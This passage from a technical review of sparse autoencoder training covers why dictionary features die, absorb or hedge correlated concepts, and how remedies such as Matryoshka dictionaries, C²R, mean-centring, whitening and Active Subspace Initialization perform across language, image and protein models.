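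The TopK column shows that features also die without an L1 penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this to similar directions in the data. On synthetic data with independent directions, their L1 autoencoders had almost no dead features. When the directions were strongly correlated, TopK lost over 95% of its features, and the L1 runs swung between dense solutions with heavy shrinkage and solutions with almost no active features. They argue that with correlated directions, small changes in the input can abruptly change the best sparse description, and a one-layer encoder cannot reproduce these abrupt changes.

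The training data can also affect how many features die. Simon and colleagues trained identical autoencoders, with the same hyperparameters and auxiliary losses, on activations from two models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

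## What sparsity does to features that occur together

A dictionary feature that stays active under the L1 penalty may not represent the underlying feature it seems to. If two underlying features often occur together, the dictionary can lower its loss by mixing part of one into the dictionary feature for the other. The mixed feature can look interpretable to anyone who checks only a few inputs.

### Why the general feature falls silent

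Suppose a network represents "animal" by a unit vector $u$ and "elephant" by a perpendicular unit vector $v$. Every elephant is an animal, so $v$ never occurs without $u$. The input is $u + v$ for an elephant and $u$ for any other animal.

A dictionary with a separate feature for each direction reconstructs the elephant with two activations of 1, so L1 and L0 are both 2. A single feature with the decoder vector $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same input with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so L1 is about 1.41 and L0 is 1.

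The dictionary still needs an "animal" feature for the other animals. If that feature also fired on elephants, the two features together would produce $2u + v$, which contains too much "animal". A negative encoder weight prevents this. With the encoder vector $u - v$ and no bias, the "animal" feature has a pre-activation of 1 on other animals, but on elephants it has

$$(u - v) \cdot (u + v) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

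The feature now means "animals except elephants", although its strongest activations still suggest "animal". Researchers call this absorption because the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

A dictionary can also absorb part of the general feature. Let the "animal" encoder be $u - \delta v$ and let the "elephant" decoder point along $v + \delta u$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The table gives the values for an elephant, with the decoder vectors scaled to length one.

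| $\delta$ | "Animal" activation | "Elephant" activation | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

L1 falls continuously as absorption increases, so gradient descent can move downhill from the correct dictionary to full absorption. L0 falls only when the "animal" feature's activation reaches zero. TopK therefore rewards full absorption, because it frees a place among the $k$ active features for another feature.

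*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the effect and proved that absorption lowers L1 in this setting. The proof allows the merged decoder vector to have a length greater than one, which exaggerates the reduction (L1 falls from 2 to 1), but the table shows that absorption also lowers L1 at unit length.

One test of the idea used four perpendicular underlying features in 50 dimensions. The first was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an L1 autoencoder with four learned features recovered them perfectly. When the second occurred only together with the first, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

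Absorption became partial when the strength of the general feature varied, because a merged feature can only add its two directions in a fixed ratio. With both underlying features at strength 1, the specific feature activated at 1.27 and the general one at 0.22, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.78. When the general strength dropped to 0.75, the general feature stopped activating. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. In a run where the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's activation still fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were present.

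### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letter of a word, a concept for which the correct labels are known. They studied Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the letter's direction from labelled examples.

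In a dictionary of about 16,000 features with an L0 of 59, one feature seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off affected the model's spelling answer far more than switching off any other feature. After the probe direction was removed from its decoder vector, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

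They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including L1 and TopK autoencoders they trained themselves. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main features are inactive and one other feature has a dominant effect. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, after which the model has already copied the letter information to another token.

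### Hedging in dictionaries that are too narrow

Absorption requires a feature for each concept. If the dictionary has room for "animal" but not for "elephant", the squared error instead causes the "animal" feature to mix part of "elephant" into its own direction. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

A simplified calculation gives the sign of the mixed-in part. Suppose the "animal" feature has an activation of 1 whenever $u$ is present and 0 otherwise, and both concepts have strength 1. When the feature is silent, only the decoder bias reconstructs the input, so the best bias is the average of those inputs. When it fires, the best sum of bias and decoder vector is the average of the inputs that contain $u$. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the best decoder vector:

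$$d = u + \big[P(v \mid u) - P(v \mid \text{not } u)\big]\, v.$$

The mixed-in part has the same sign as the correlation between the concepts. If a fifth of animals are elephants and every elephant is an animal, $d = u + 0.2v$. This lowers the average squared error on animals from 0.20 to 0.16, because a small error on every animal adds less to the average than a large error on a fifth of them.

Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with a single feature on two underlying features and found the same signs.

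| Relation of $v$ to $u$ | $P(v \mid u)$ | $P(v \mid \text{not } u)$ | Part of $v$ in the feature | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | None | Not needed |
| Occurs only with $u$ | 0.2 | 0 | Positive | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negative | No |

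The sparsity penalty reduces hedging only if hedging makes the feature fire more often. With a positive correlation, the encoder also picks up a positive component of $v$, so the feature fires on some inputs that contain $v$ alone. An L1 coefficient of 0.001 left the hedging in place, while 0.1 removed it. Hedging causes no extra firings to penalise if $v$ occurs only with $u$ or if the encoder weight is negative.

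A negative component also means that the "animal" feature subtracts a little of $v$ whenever it fires. Another feature may have to add it back, which is a mild form of cancellation. A dictionary wide enough to have a feature for each concept learned both correctly in the two correlated cases, but in the hierarchical case it replaced hedging with absorption.

One experiment measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B by training an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, adding 64 features and training it on another 250 million. A copy continued training without the new features. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder vectors should lose the parts that the new features now represent. The experiment measured this change and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.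 In one example, a new feature for style sheets in web pages took part of its direction from an older feature for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link style sheets.

L1 autoencoders hedged less than BatchTopK autoencoders, which set L0 across a batch. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty removes some of the hedging between positively correlated concepts, as it did in their small experiment.

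### Setting L0 too low

A dictionary that is wide enough can still hedge, mixing correlated concepts into one feature, if too few of its features may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first concept was correlated with the other four. They initialized a BatchTopK autoencoder with the correct dictionary and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. Its features for the other four concepts each picked up part of the first, with the same sign as the correlation.

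A larger experiment had 50 underlying features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 11, the autoencoder learned all of them. With L0 set to 18, it mixed some features but got many right. With L0 set to 5, it got every feature wrong, yet its dictionary reconstructed the data better than the correct one did at that L0, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. The paper proves that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error.

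This undermines a common way of comparing autoencoders, plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. At a low L0, the plot would favour the dictionary with mixed features.

Whether L0 starts above or below its final value also matters. When L0 fell gradually from 20 to 11 over the first 25,000 of 30,000 steps, the features ended up correct. When it rose from 2 to 11 over the same period, many stayed wrong. Raising the L1 coefficient from zero during training, as in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, lowers L0 toward its final value and so should avoid this problem.

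The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors, since features that mix the same concepts have more similar decoder vectors. In their synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, probes that used only a few features also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

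The estimate is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding an exact value, because some of the curves have a wide, flat minimum. The best L0 may also differ between concepts. In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest features at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though the results varied by letter. The benchmark covers many more kinds of concept, so it is better evidence for choosing an L0 for general use.

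### Duplicate features along curved manifolds

Some underlying features may need more than one direction. The days of the week, for instance, could lie on a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines whether a dictionary would waste many nearly identical features on such a curved shape, or manifold.

L1 autoencoders trained on a synthetic circle learned features that each covered a short arc, and adding more features kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens. Some higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000 features. If learning a rare concept lowers the loss less than covering another piece of a common manifold, the dictionary covers the manifold first. In a simulation with one such manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

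The effect disappeared when the signal varied in strength, as it more realistically would. For points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each sign. This is probably because a ReLU feature needs a fixed negative bias to select a short arc, and the arc's width then changes with distance. With a bias of −0.9, a feature covers 26 degrees to each side at distance 1 and 63 degrees at distance 2, but never fires at distance 0.5.

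Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste features in this way. In some Gemma Scope dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead, with no activations over more than 250 million tokens. They wonder whether training had started to cover a manifold and then killed one feature of each pair to reduce L0. A dictionary trained with an L1 penalty on Inception-v1, an image model, had a larger share of near-duplicates. L1 does little to discourage exact copies, since two identical features with activations of 0.5 incur the same L1 penalty as one with an activation of 1.

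### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka autoencoders in 2025 to make general features more reliable. They train nested dictionaries together, so that the first $m$ features must reconstruct the input without the rest:

$$L = \sum_m \big(\lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m\big).$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, which is zero for TopK designs. If the smallest dictionary contains "animal" but not "elephant", turning off "animal" on the input $u + v$ raises that dictionary's squared error from 1 to 2, which discourages absorption.

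But the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption gives the general feature's encoder a negative weight on the specific concept, while hedging gives it a positive one. They therefore multiplied the loss of each inner dictionary by an adjustable coefficient. In a synthetic example with one general and three specific concepts, a coefficient of 0.25 made the two effects nearly cancel, and the autoencoder learned almost perfect features.

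On Gemma-2-2B, they trained autoencoders with five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 features, using ten random seeds for each setting. Giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one kept absorption low and gave better results than standard and ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on feature splitting, probing and one test of targeted changes to the model. Higher weights did better on a second test of targeted changes, which the researchers could not fully explain. They also show that one weight per dictionary cannot always balance the two effects for every feature.

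### Penalising inconsistent use across inputs

L1 and TopK assess each input separately, so they cannot detect that "animal" fires on most animals but not on elephants. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty that compares activations across a batch. For each feature $i$, it finds the feature $j$ with the most similar decoder vector and adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_j \rVert\big),$$

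averaged over all features. $Z_i$ lists the activations of feature $i$ across the batch, $\lVert Z_i \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two decoder vectors, or zero if that cosine is negative.

In a batch of one elephant and four other animals, the total L1 is 6 with separate features and 5.41 with absorption, so an L1 penalty favours absorption. Penalising the sum of the two features' L2 norms across the batch favours separation, because that sum is 3.24 with separate features and 3.41 with absorption.

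The norms alone do not remove absorption completely. In this example, their sum is lowest, at 3.16, when the elephant feature absorbs a third of "animal". In general, the norms counteract absorption only above a certain level, and Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of the absorbed pairs in their trained dictionaries were above it. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ counteracts the remaining absorption because it makes the penalty zero when the decoder vectors are perpendicular.

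The main comparison used dictionaries of 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 100. OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalises similar decoder vectors without using activations. The reconstruction score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions when it replaces the model's internal vectors, and the best score is 1. The Gemma results are averages over five seeds with 95% confidence intervals, while the results for the other two models come from one run each.

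| Method | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Llama-3-8B | Absorption, Qwen3-8B | Reconstruction score, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.0074 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.0032 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.098 | 0.0034 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.0018 | 0.9628 |

C²R cut absorption on Gemma to about a third of the BatchTopK level without hurting reconstruction. Matryoshka had even lower absorption on both Gemma and Llama in the paper's results, although the paper claims the lowest for C²R. C²R's advantage over OrtSAE, which uses a simpler penalty on decoder similarity, is uncertain because their intervals overlap. On Qwen, C²R lowered the reconstruction score from BatchTopK's 0.9889 to 0.9874, close to Matryoshka's 0.9870.

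Matryoshka also scored highest on two tests of whether changing selected features changes only the intended concept. It scored 0.117 and 0.037, compared with 0.105 and 0.023 for C²R and 0.035 and 0.005 for BatchTopK.

Doubling the strength of the C²R penalty lowered absorption on Gemma from 0.059 to 0.043 in a single run, but also lowered the reconstruction score from 0.963 to 0.952. The penalty also left 0.90% of features dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK, though Jin and colleagues do not report how many tokens they used to count dead features. They warn that C²R may suppress distinct concepts whose directions happen to be similar. They did not measure hedging, so it is unclear whether C²R avoids the trade-off that limits Matryoshka dictionaries.

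## Features that are dead before training begins

On some models, most features of a new autoencoder do not fire on any input even before the first training step, so an L1 penalty, which acts only on features that fire, cannot have silenced them. Simon and colleagues found that identical autoencoders lost almost no features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3. They trace the difference to the average input. If this average is large compared with the variation between inputs, a feature's random starting direction largely determines whether it fires on every input, on some or on none.

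### The constant part of a pre-activation

Let $\mu$ be the average input over many tokens. All biases start at zero, so the first pre-activations are

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal depends on what the input contains.

Simon and colleagues give an example in which one input coordinate is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with an encoder weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets about 10 added to its pre-activation, and a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets about 10 subtracted. If each encoder vector has length one, the other coordinates together contribute variation with a standard deviation of only about 1, so the first feature fires on every token and the second never fires.

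The severity of the problem depends on the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. With 100 varying coordinates in the example, $\lVert \sigma \rVert$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 100. It makes no difference whether one coordinate has a large average or several share it, because only the length of $\mu$ enters the ratio.

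### Deriving the two death rates

Each encoder vector starts as a random unit vector. In $d$ dimensions, its dot product with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert v \rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The shift therefore has a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across features. By the same argument, a typical feature's signal has a standard deviation of $\lVert \sigma \rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across inputs.

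A feature is dead by ReLU if even its largest signal cannot lift the pre-activation above zero. Among $N$ inputs, the largest signal is roughly $C$ standard deviations, with $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. Here $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. For the 100,000 inputs that Simon and colleagues used, $C$ is 4.26. The feature is dead if its shift is below $-C\lVert \sigma \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

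$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The dimension $d$ cancels, so the formula applies equally to small and large models.

Under TopK, a feature must also rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ pre-activations on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is high, the shifts differ so much between features that nearly the same $k$ features win every time. The bar is then the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ features exceed, which is $t_k \lVert \mu \rVert/\sqrt{d}$ with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. Replacing zero with this bar in the derivation gives

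$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This second rate includes the features that are dead by ReLU, since they cannot exceed the higher threshold either. For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. The table gives both rates for several values of $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% (too low) |
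| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Without limit | 50% | 99.2% |

At very high $\gamma$, half of the features point away from the mean and never fire, and every input activates the same 64 features.

The TopK formula is accurate only at high $\gamma$, above about 3 in tests on synthetic data. At $\gamma = 1$, the signals are as large as the shifts, which spreads out the pre-activations on each input and raises the bar. A rough correction is to replace $\lVert \mu \rVert$ in the bar with the typical length of an input, $\sqrt{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma \rVert^2}$. This raises the estimate for $\gamma = 1$ from 3% to about 20% and hardly changes the estimate for $\gamma = 15$.

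The number of test inputs matters much less here than for rare but live features. At $\gamma = 15$, testing on a million inputs instead of 10,000 lowers the predicted ReLU death rate only from 40% to 38%.

### How well γ predicts real death rates

On synthetic data, Simon and colleagues raised $\gamma$ by increasing the mean and, in a separate test, by reducing the variation. Death rates followed the same curves both times, which is good evidence that the ratio itself causes features to die.

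Simon and colleagues then measured 454 layers from 19 models of text, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate before training was 0.82 for features dead by ReLU and 0.89 for features dead by TopK. These correlations show only that layers with a higher $\gamma$ tend to have more dead features. But many of the ReLU rates also lay close to the predicted curve, which had no parameters fitted to the data.

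The formula was least accurate in layers where extreme signals are more common than a normal distribution predicts. In layer 29 of ESM3, a protein model, the largest signal for a typical random direction was 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. Such signals occasionally activate features that the formula counts as dead. Some layers of ESM3 and a related model, with $\gamma$ between 5 and 15, had 5–15% fewer ReLU-dead features than predicted.

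$\gamma$ is best measured after bringing all tokens to a common scale, because differences in scale between tokens inflate $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ look too small. These differences don't affect which features rank in the top $k$, since multiplying an input by a positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. In the image model DINOv3-7B, the layers with the worst offsets also had the most uneven scales, so the unscaled $\gamma$ was negatively correlated with feature death, at −0.61.

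### A fast recovery and a slow one

Features that are dead under TopK revive when live features shrink, and those that are dead under ReLU revive when the shared bias moves. Simon and colleagues found that the second kind takes far longer to revive.

At first, the features best aligned with the mean fire on every input, and training makes them reconstruct the mean. Their activations grow until these features capture the mean, then fall. This lowers the activation needed to enter the top $k$, so other features can fire. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, TopK-dead features revived within about 200,000 steps, and freezing the shared bias made almost no difference.

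Whether ReLU-dead features revive depends on the shared bias $b$, which the autoencoder subtracts from the input before encoding. This makes each feature's shift $w_i \cdot (\mu - b)$, which vanishes as $b$ approaches $\mu$. These features stayed dead permanently when the bias was frozen. They revived slowly when it was trainable, and some were still dead after 2 million steps.

The bias approaches the mean more slowly when the mean is larger. For $\gamma$ up to 5, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At $\gamma = 20$, it had reached about 90% after 2 million steps, and at $\gamma \geq 30$ only 50–70%, with 75–90% of features still dead.

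The bias learns the mean slowly partly because the gradient for an encoder weight is proportional to the input, while the gradient for a bias is not. Features therefore adapt to a large mean faster than the bias does, and once they reconstruct the mean, little error remains to move the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the features, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps when the features trained alongside it.

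The time dead features take to recover depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of features dead, which matches the formula. But the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3.

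The absolute size matters so much because, under a steady gradient, the Adam optimiser moves each parameter by about the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a bias coordinate would need about 5 million steps to move by 500 and 800 million to move by 80,000.

### Why AuxK helps only at moderate γ

AuxK is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features on the error left by live ones. It uses only positive pre-activations, so features that are dead by ReLU get no direct gradient from it. It could still affect them indirectly, because in the version described in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the auxiliary gradient also reaches the shared bias, which affects every pre-activation. But Simon and colleagues found that the bias learned the mean no faster with AuxK than without it.

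AuxK reduces the number of ReLU-dead features by preventing new deaths. When the activations of live features fall, some pre-activations drop below zero, and features that were alive or TopK-dead become ReLU-dead. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. On synthetic data without AuxK, collateral death offset a growing share of the recovery.

| $\gamma$ | New ReLU deaths per TopK-dead feature revived |
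|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 30 and above | about 1 |

At $\gamma = 30$ the total number of dead features therefore stays almost constant, although many features change state. The same happened in a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, where TopK deaths fell by 79 percentage points while ReLU deaths rose by 76.

AuxK gives TopK-dead features a gradient during this period and helps keep their pre-activations above zero. This kept collateral death near zero up to a $\gamma$ of about 20, which can determine whether features recover fully or stay dead. At 30, AuxK no longer prevented collateral death because the activations fell too far. Most ReLU-dead features at such a high $\gamma$ have been dead since the start, so preventing new deaths would do little for them.

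### Starting the bias at the centre of the data

If the mean $\mu$ causes the deaths, initialising the shared bias $b$ to $\mu$ should prevent them, because the shift $w_i \cdot (\mu - b)$ is then zero for every feature. This method, called mean-centring, adds no computation during training. Without any auxiliary loss, it cut the share of features dead at initialisation from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

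The benefit of mean-centring lasted through training. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of an ordinary run and about 25% at the end of a run with AuxK, while the share in a mean-centred run stayed near zero. Simon and colleagues also counted how many of 187 biological concepts had at least one feature that detected them well (an F1 score above 0.7, where 1 is perfect).

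| Features in the dictionary | Concepts, ordinary start | Concepts, mean-centred start |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centred dictionary of 2,048 features captured more concepts than the ordinary one of 8,192. However, a lower death rate does not guarantee that a dictionary captures more concepts. Rescaling each input with layer normalisation reduced the share of dead features on ESM3 to about 20%, but the resulting features captured fewer concepts than those from an ordinary run.

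On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, centring raised the average cosine similarity between each underlying feature and its closest dictionary feature from 0.38 to 0.97. It made little difference for models with a low $\gamma$, such as GPT-2.

Centring also helped JumpReLU autoencoders, reducing dead features on the image model DINOv2-L from 62.8% to zero. On AlphaFold3 and the DNA model Evo1, centred JumpReLU autoencoders also had no dead features, but more than 640 features were active at once instead of the intended 64. The death rate is misleading in those two cases because the autoencoders had lost their sparsity.

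A few tokens with extreme values can pull the arithmetic mean far from the typical input, so Simon and colleagues instead use the geometric median as the centre, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs. The two nearly coincide on 15 of their 19 models. The table gives the share of features dead at initialisation for the other four, each at the layer with the largest difference.

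| Model | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

Researchers used the remedy before they had the explanation. In 2024, Gao and colleagues initialized their bias to the geometric median of a data sample, following Bricken and colleagues. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe dropped the step of subtracting the bias from the input. Simon and colleagues point out that Anthropic's January 2025 recipe implicitly accounts for the mean by setting encoder biases so that features start out firing at a target rate.

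### When the inputs vary in only a few directions

In layer 14 of Evo1, centring reduced the share of features dead at initialisation only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. TopK caused all the remaining deaths.

The inputs in this layer have 4,096 dimensions, but 99% of their variance lies along four directions. In the extreme case where centred inputs varied along a single direction $e$, every pre-activation would be a multiple of $w_i \cdot e$. The $k$ features with the largest $w_i \cdot e$ would fire on one half of the inputs, and the $k$ with the most negative would fire on the other half. At most $2k$ features could fire, so with $k = 64$, over 98% of a dictionary of 8,192 features would be dead.

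Whitening removes this imbalance. It expresses the centred input in its principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for successively less of the variance, and divides each component by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde{x} = D^{-1/2} E^{\top} (x - \mu).$$

The columns of $E$ are the principal directions and $D$ contains their variances. After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so a feature's random direction gives it no advantage over other features.

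Simon and colleagues used whitening to test whether the uneven variance caused the deaths. They raised each variance on Evo1 to the power $1 - \alpha$, so that $\alpha = 0$ leaves the data unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ whitens them fully. As $\alpha$ increased, the share of dead features fell steadily from 73%, reaching zero at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6. Scaling each original coordinate separately lowered the share only to 49%, because it does not remove correlations between coordinates.

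The next table shows feature deaths under TopK at initialisation, using the layer of each model that had the most dead features after centring. Effective rank measures how many directions the variance is spread over, and is given here as a share of the full dimension.

| Model and layer | Effective rank | Untreated | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
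| DINOv3-7B, 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| DINOv2-L, 1 | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ESM3, 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, 11 | 45.53% | 32.7% | 0.0% | 0% |

Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension. This rule is cautious, since three of the eight models below that limit had no more than 2.3% dead features after centring alone.

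Whitening can change what the autoencoder learns. If the loss is the squared error of the whitened input, an error in a direction where the input hardly varies counts as much as one in a direction where it varies a lot. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) avoided this by converting the reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the error. Only the encoder's input and the sparsity penalty used the whitened scale.

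The table compares ordinary and whitened autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of classifiers that each use a single feature. One intervention score measures how well deleting selected features removes a spurious correlation, and the other measures how specifically the deletion affects one class.

| Score | L1, ordinary | L1, whitened | TopK, ordinary | TopK, whitened |
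|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted deletion | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved probing for both the L1 and TopK autoencoders but made reconstruction somewhat worse. Intervention scores improved significantly only for the L1 autoencoders. Part of the L1 improvement may come from a change in L0, because whitening changes the scale of the inputs and the same L1 coefficient may then have produced a different L0. The TopK comparison is more reliable because it fixes L0, and it supports whitening for better probing but not for better interventions.

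### Attention outputs and Active Subspace Initialization

Language models have a milder form of the same problem in their attention layers, which move information between tokens. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, while MLP outputs and the residual stream (the running sum to which every layer adds) are closer to 90%.

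In one study, TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features were trained on 4,096-dimensional activation vectors from Llama-3.1-8B. A feature counted as dead if it did not fire for 10 million tokens.

| Inputs | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, attention | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
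| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Far more features died on attention outputs in every layer. But rank cannot be the only cause. At an L0 of 32, almost half of the features died on layer 15's residual stream and almost none on layer 23's, although the ranks are nearly equal. Wang and colleagues call the relationship a strong correlation and do not settle the mechanism. They initialize the biases at zero, so an offset in the mean could also have contributed.

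Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes the starting weights and leaves the data alone. It finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, 768 of the 4,096 by default, and projects the random decoder vectors onto them. The encoder vectors start as copies. If the columns of $V$ are the chosen directions and the rows of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the decoder vectors, then

$$W_{\mathrm{dec}} \leftarrow W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, V V^{\top}, \qquad W_{\mathrm{enc}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}.$$

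No feature then starts out pointing mainly in directions where the inputs hardly vary. Projecting onto random directions instead made every result worse.

On the attention outputs of layer 15, with L0 set to 50, ordinary training left an average of 16,144 of the 32,768 features dead. AuxK left 55 dead, and the new initialisation left 4. The normalised squared error fell from 0.334 to 0.322 with AuxK and to 0.317 with the new initialisation.

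On layer 7, the initialisation left 5,308 features dead and AuxK only 98, yet the initialisation had the lower error, 0.289 compared with 0.298. The same happened in very large dictionaries. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features AuxK revives add little to the reconstruction, so a death count alone is a poor way to compare remedies.

The method brought almost no improvement on the residual stream of layer 15, where the rank is close to full. It is also limited on the extreme layers that Simon and colleagues studied, where one direction still dominates among the first 768. On Evo1, they had few dead features only when they kept one or two directions. This confines the whole dictionary to a line or a plane at the start, so whitening is the safer choice for such layers.

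The two papers' effective ranks are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues compute the rank from standard deviations, while Simon and colleagues use variances, which gives lower values. For two directions with standard deviations of 10 and 1, Wang and colleagues' method gives 1.36 and Simon and colleagues' gives 1.06.

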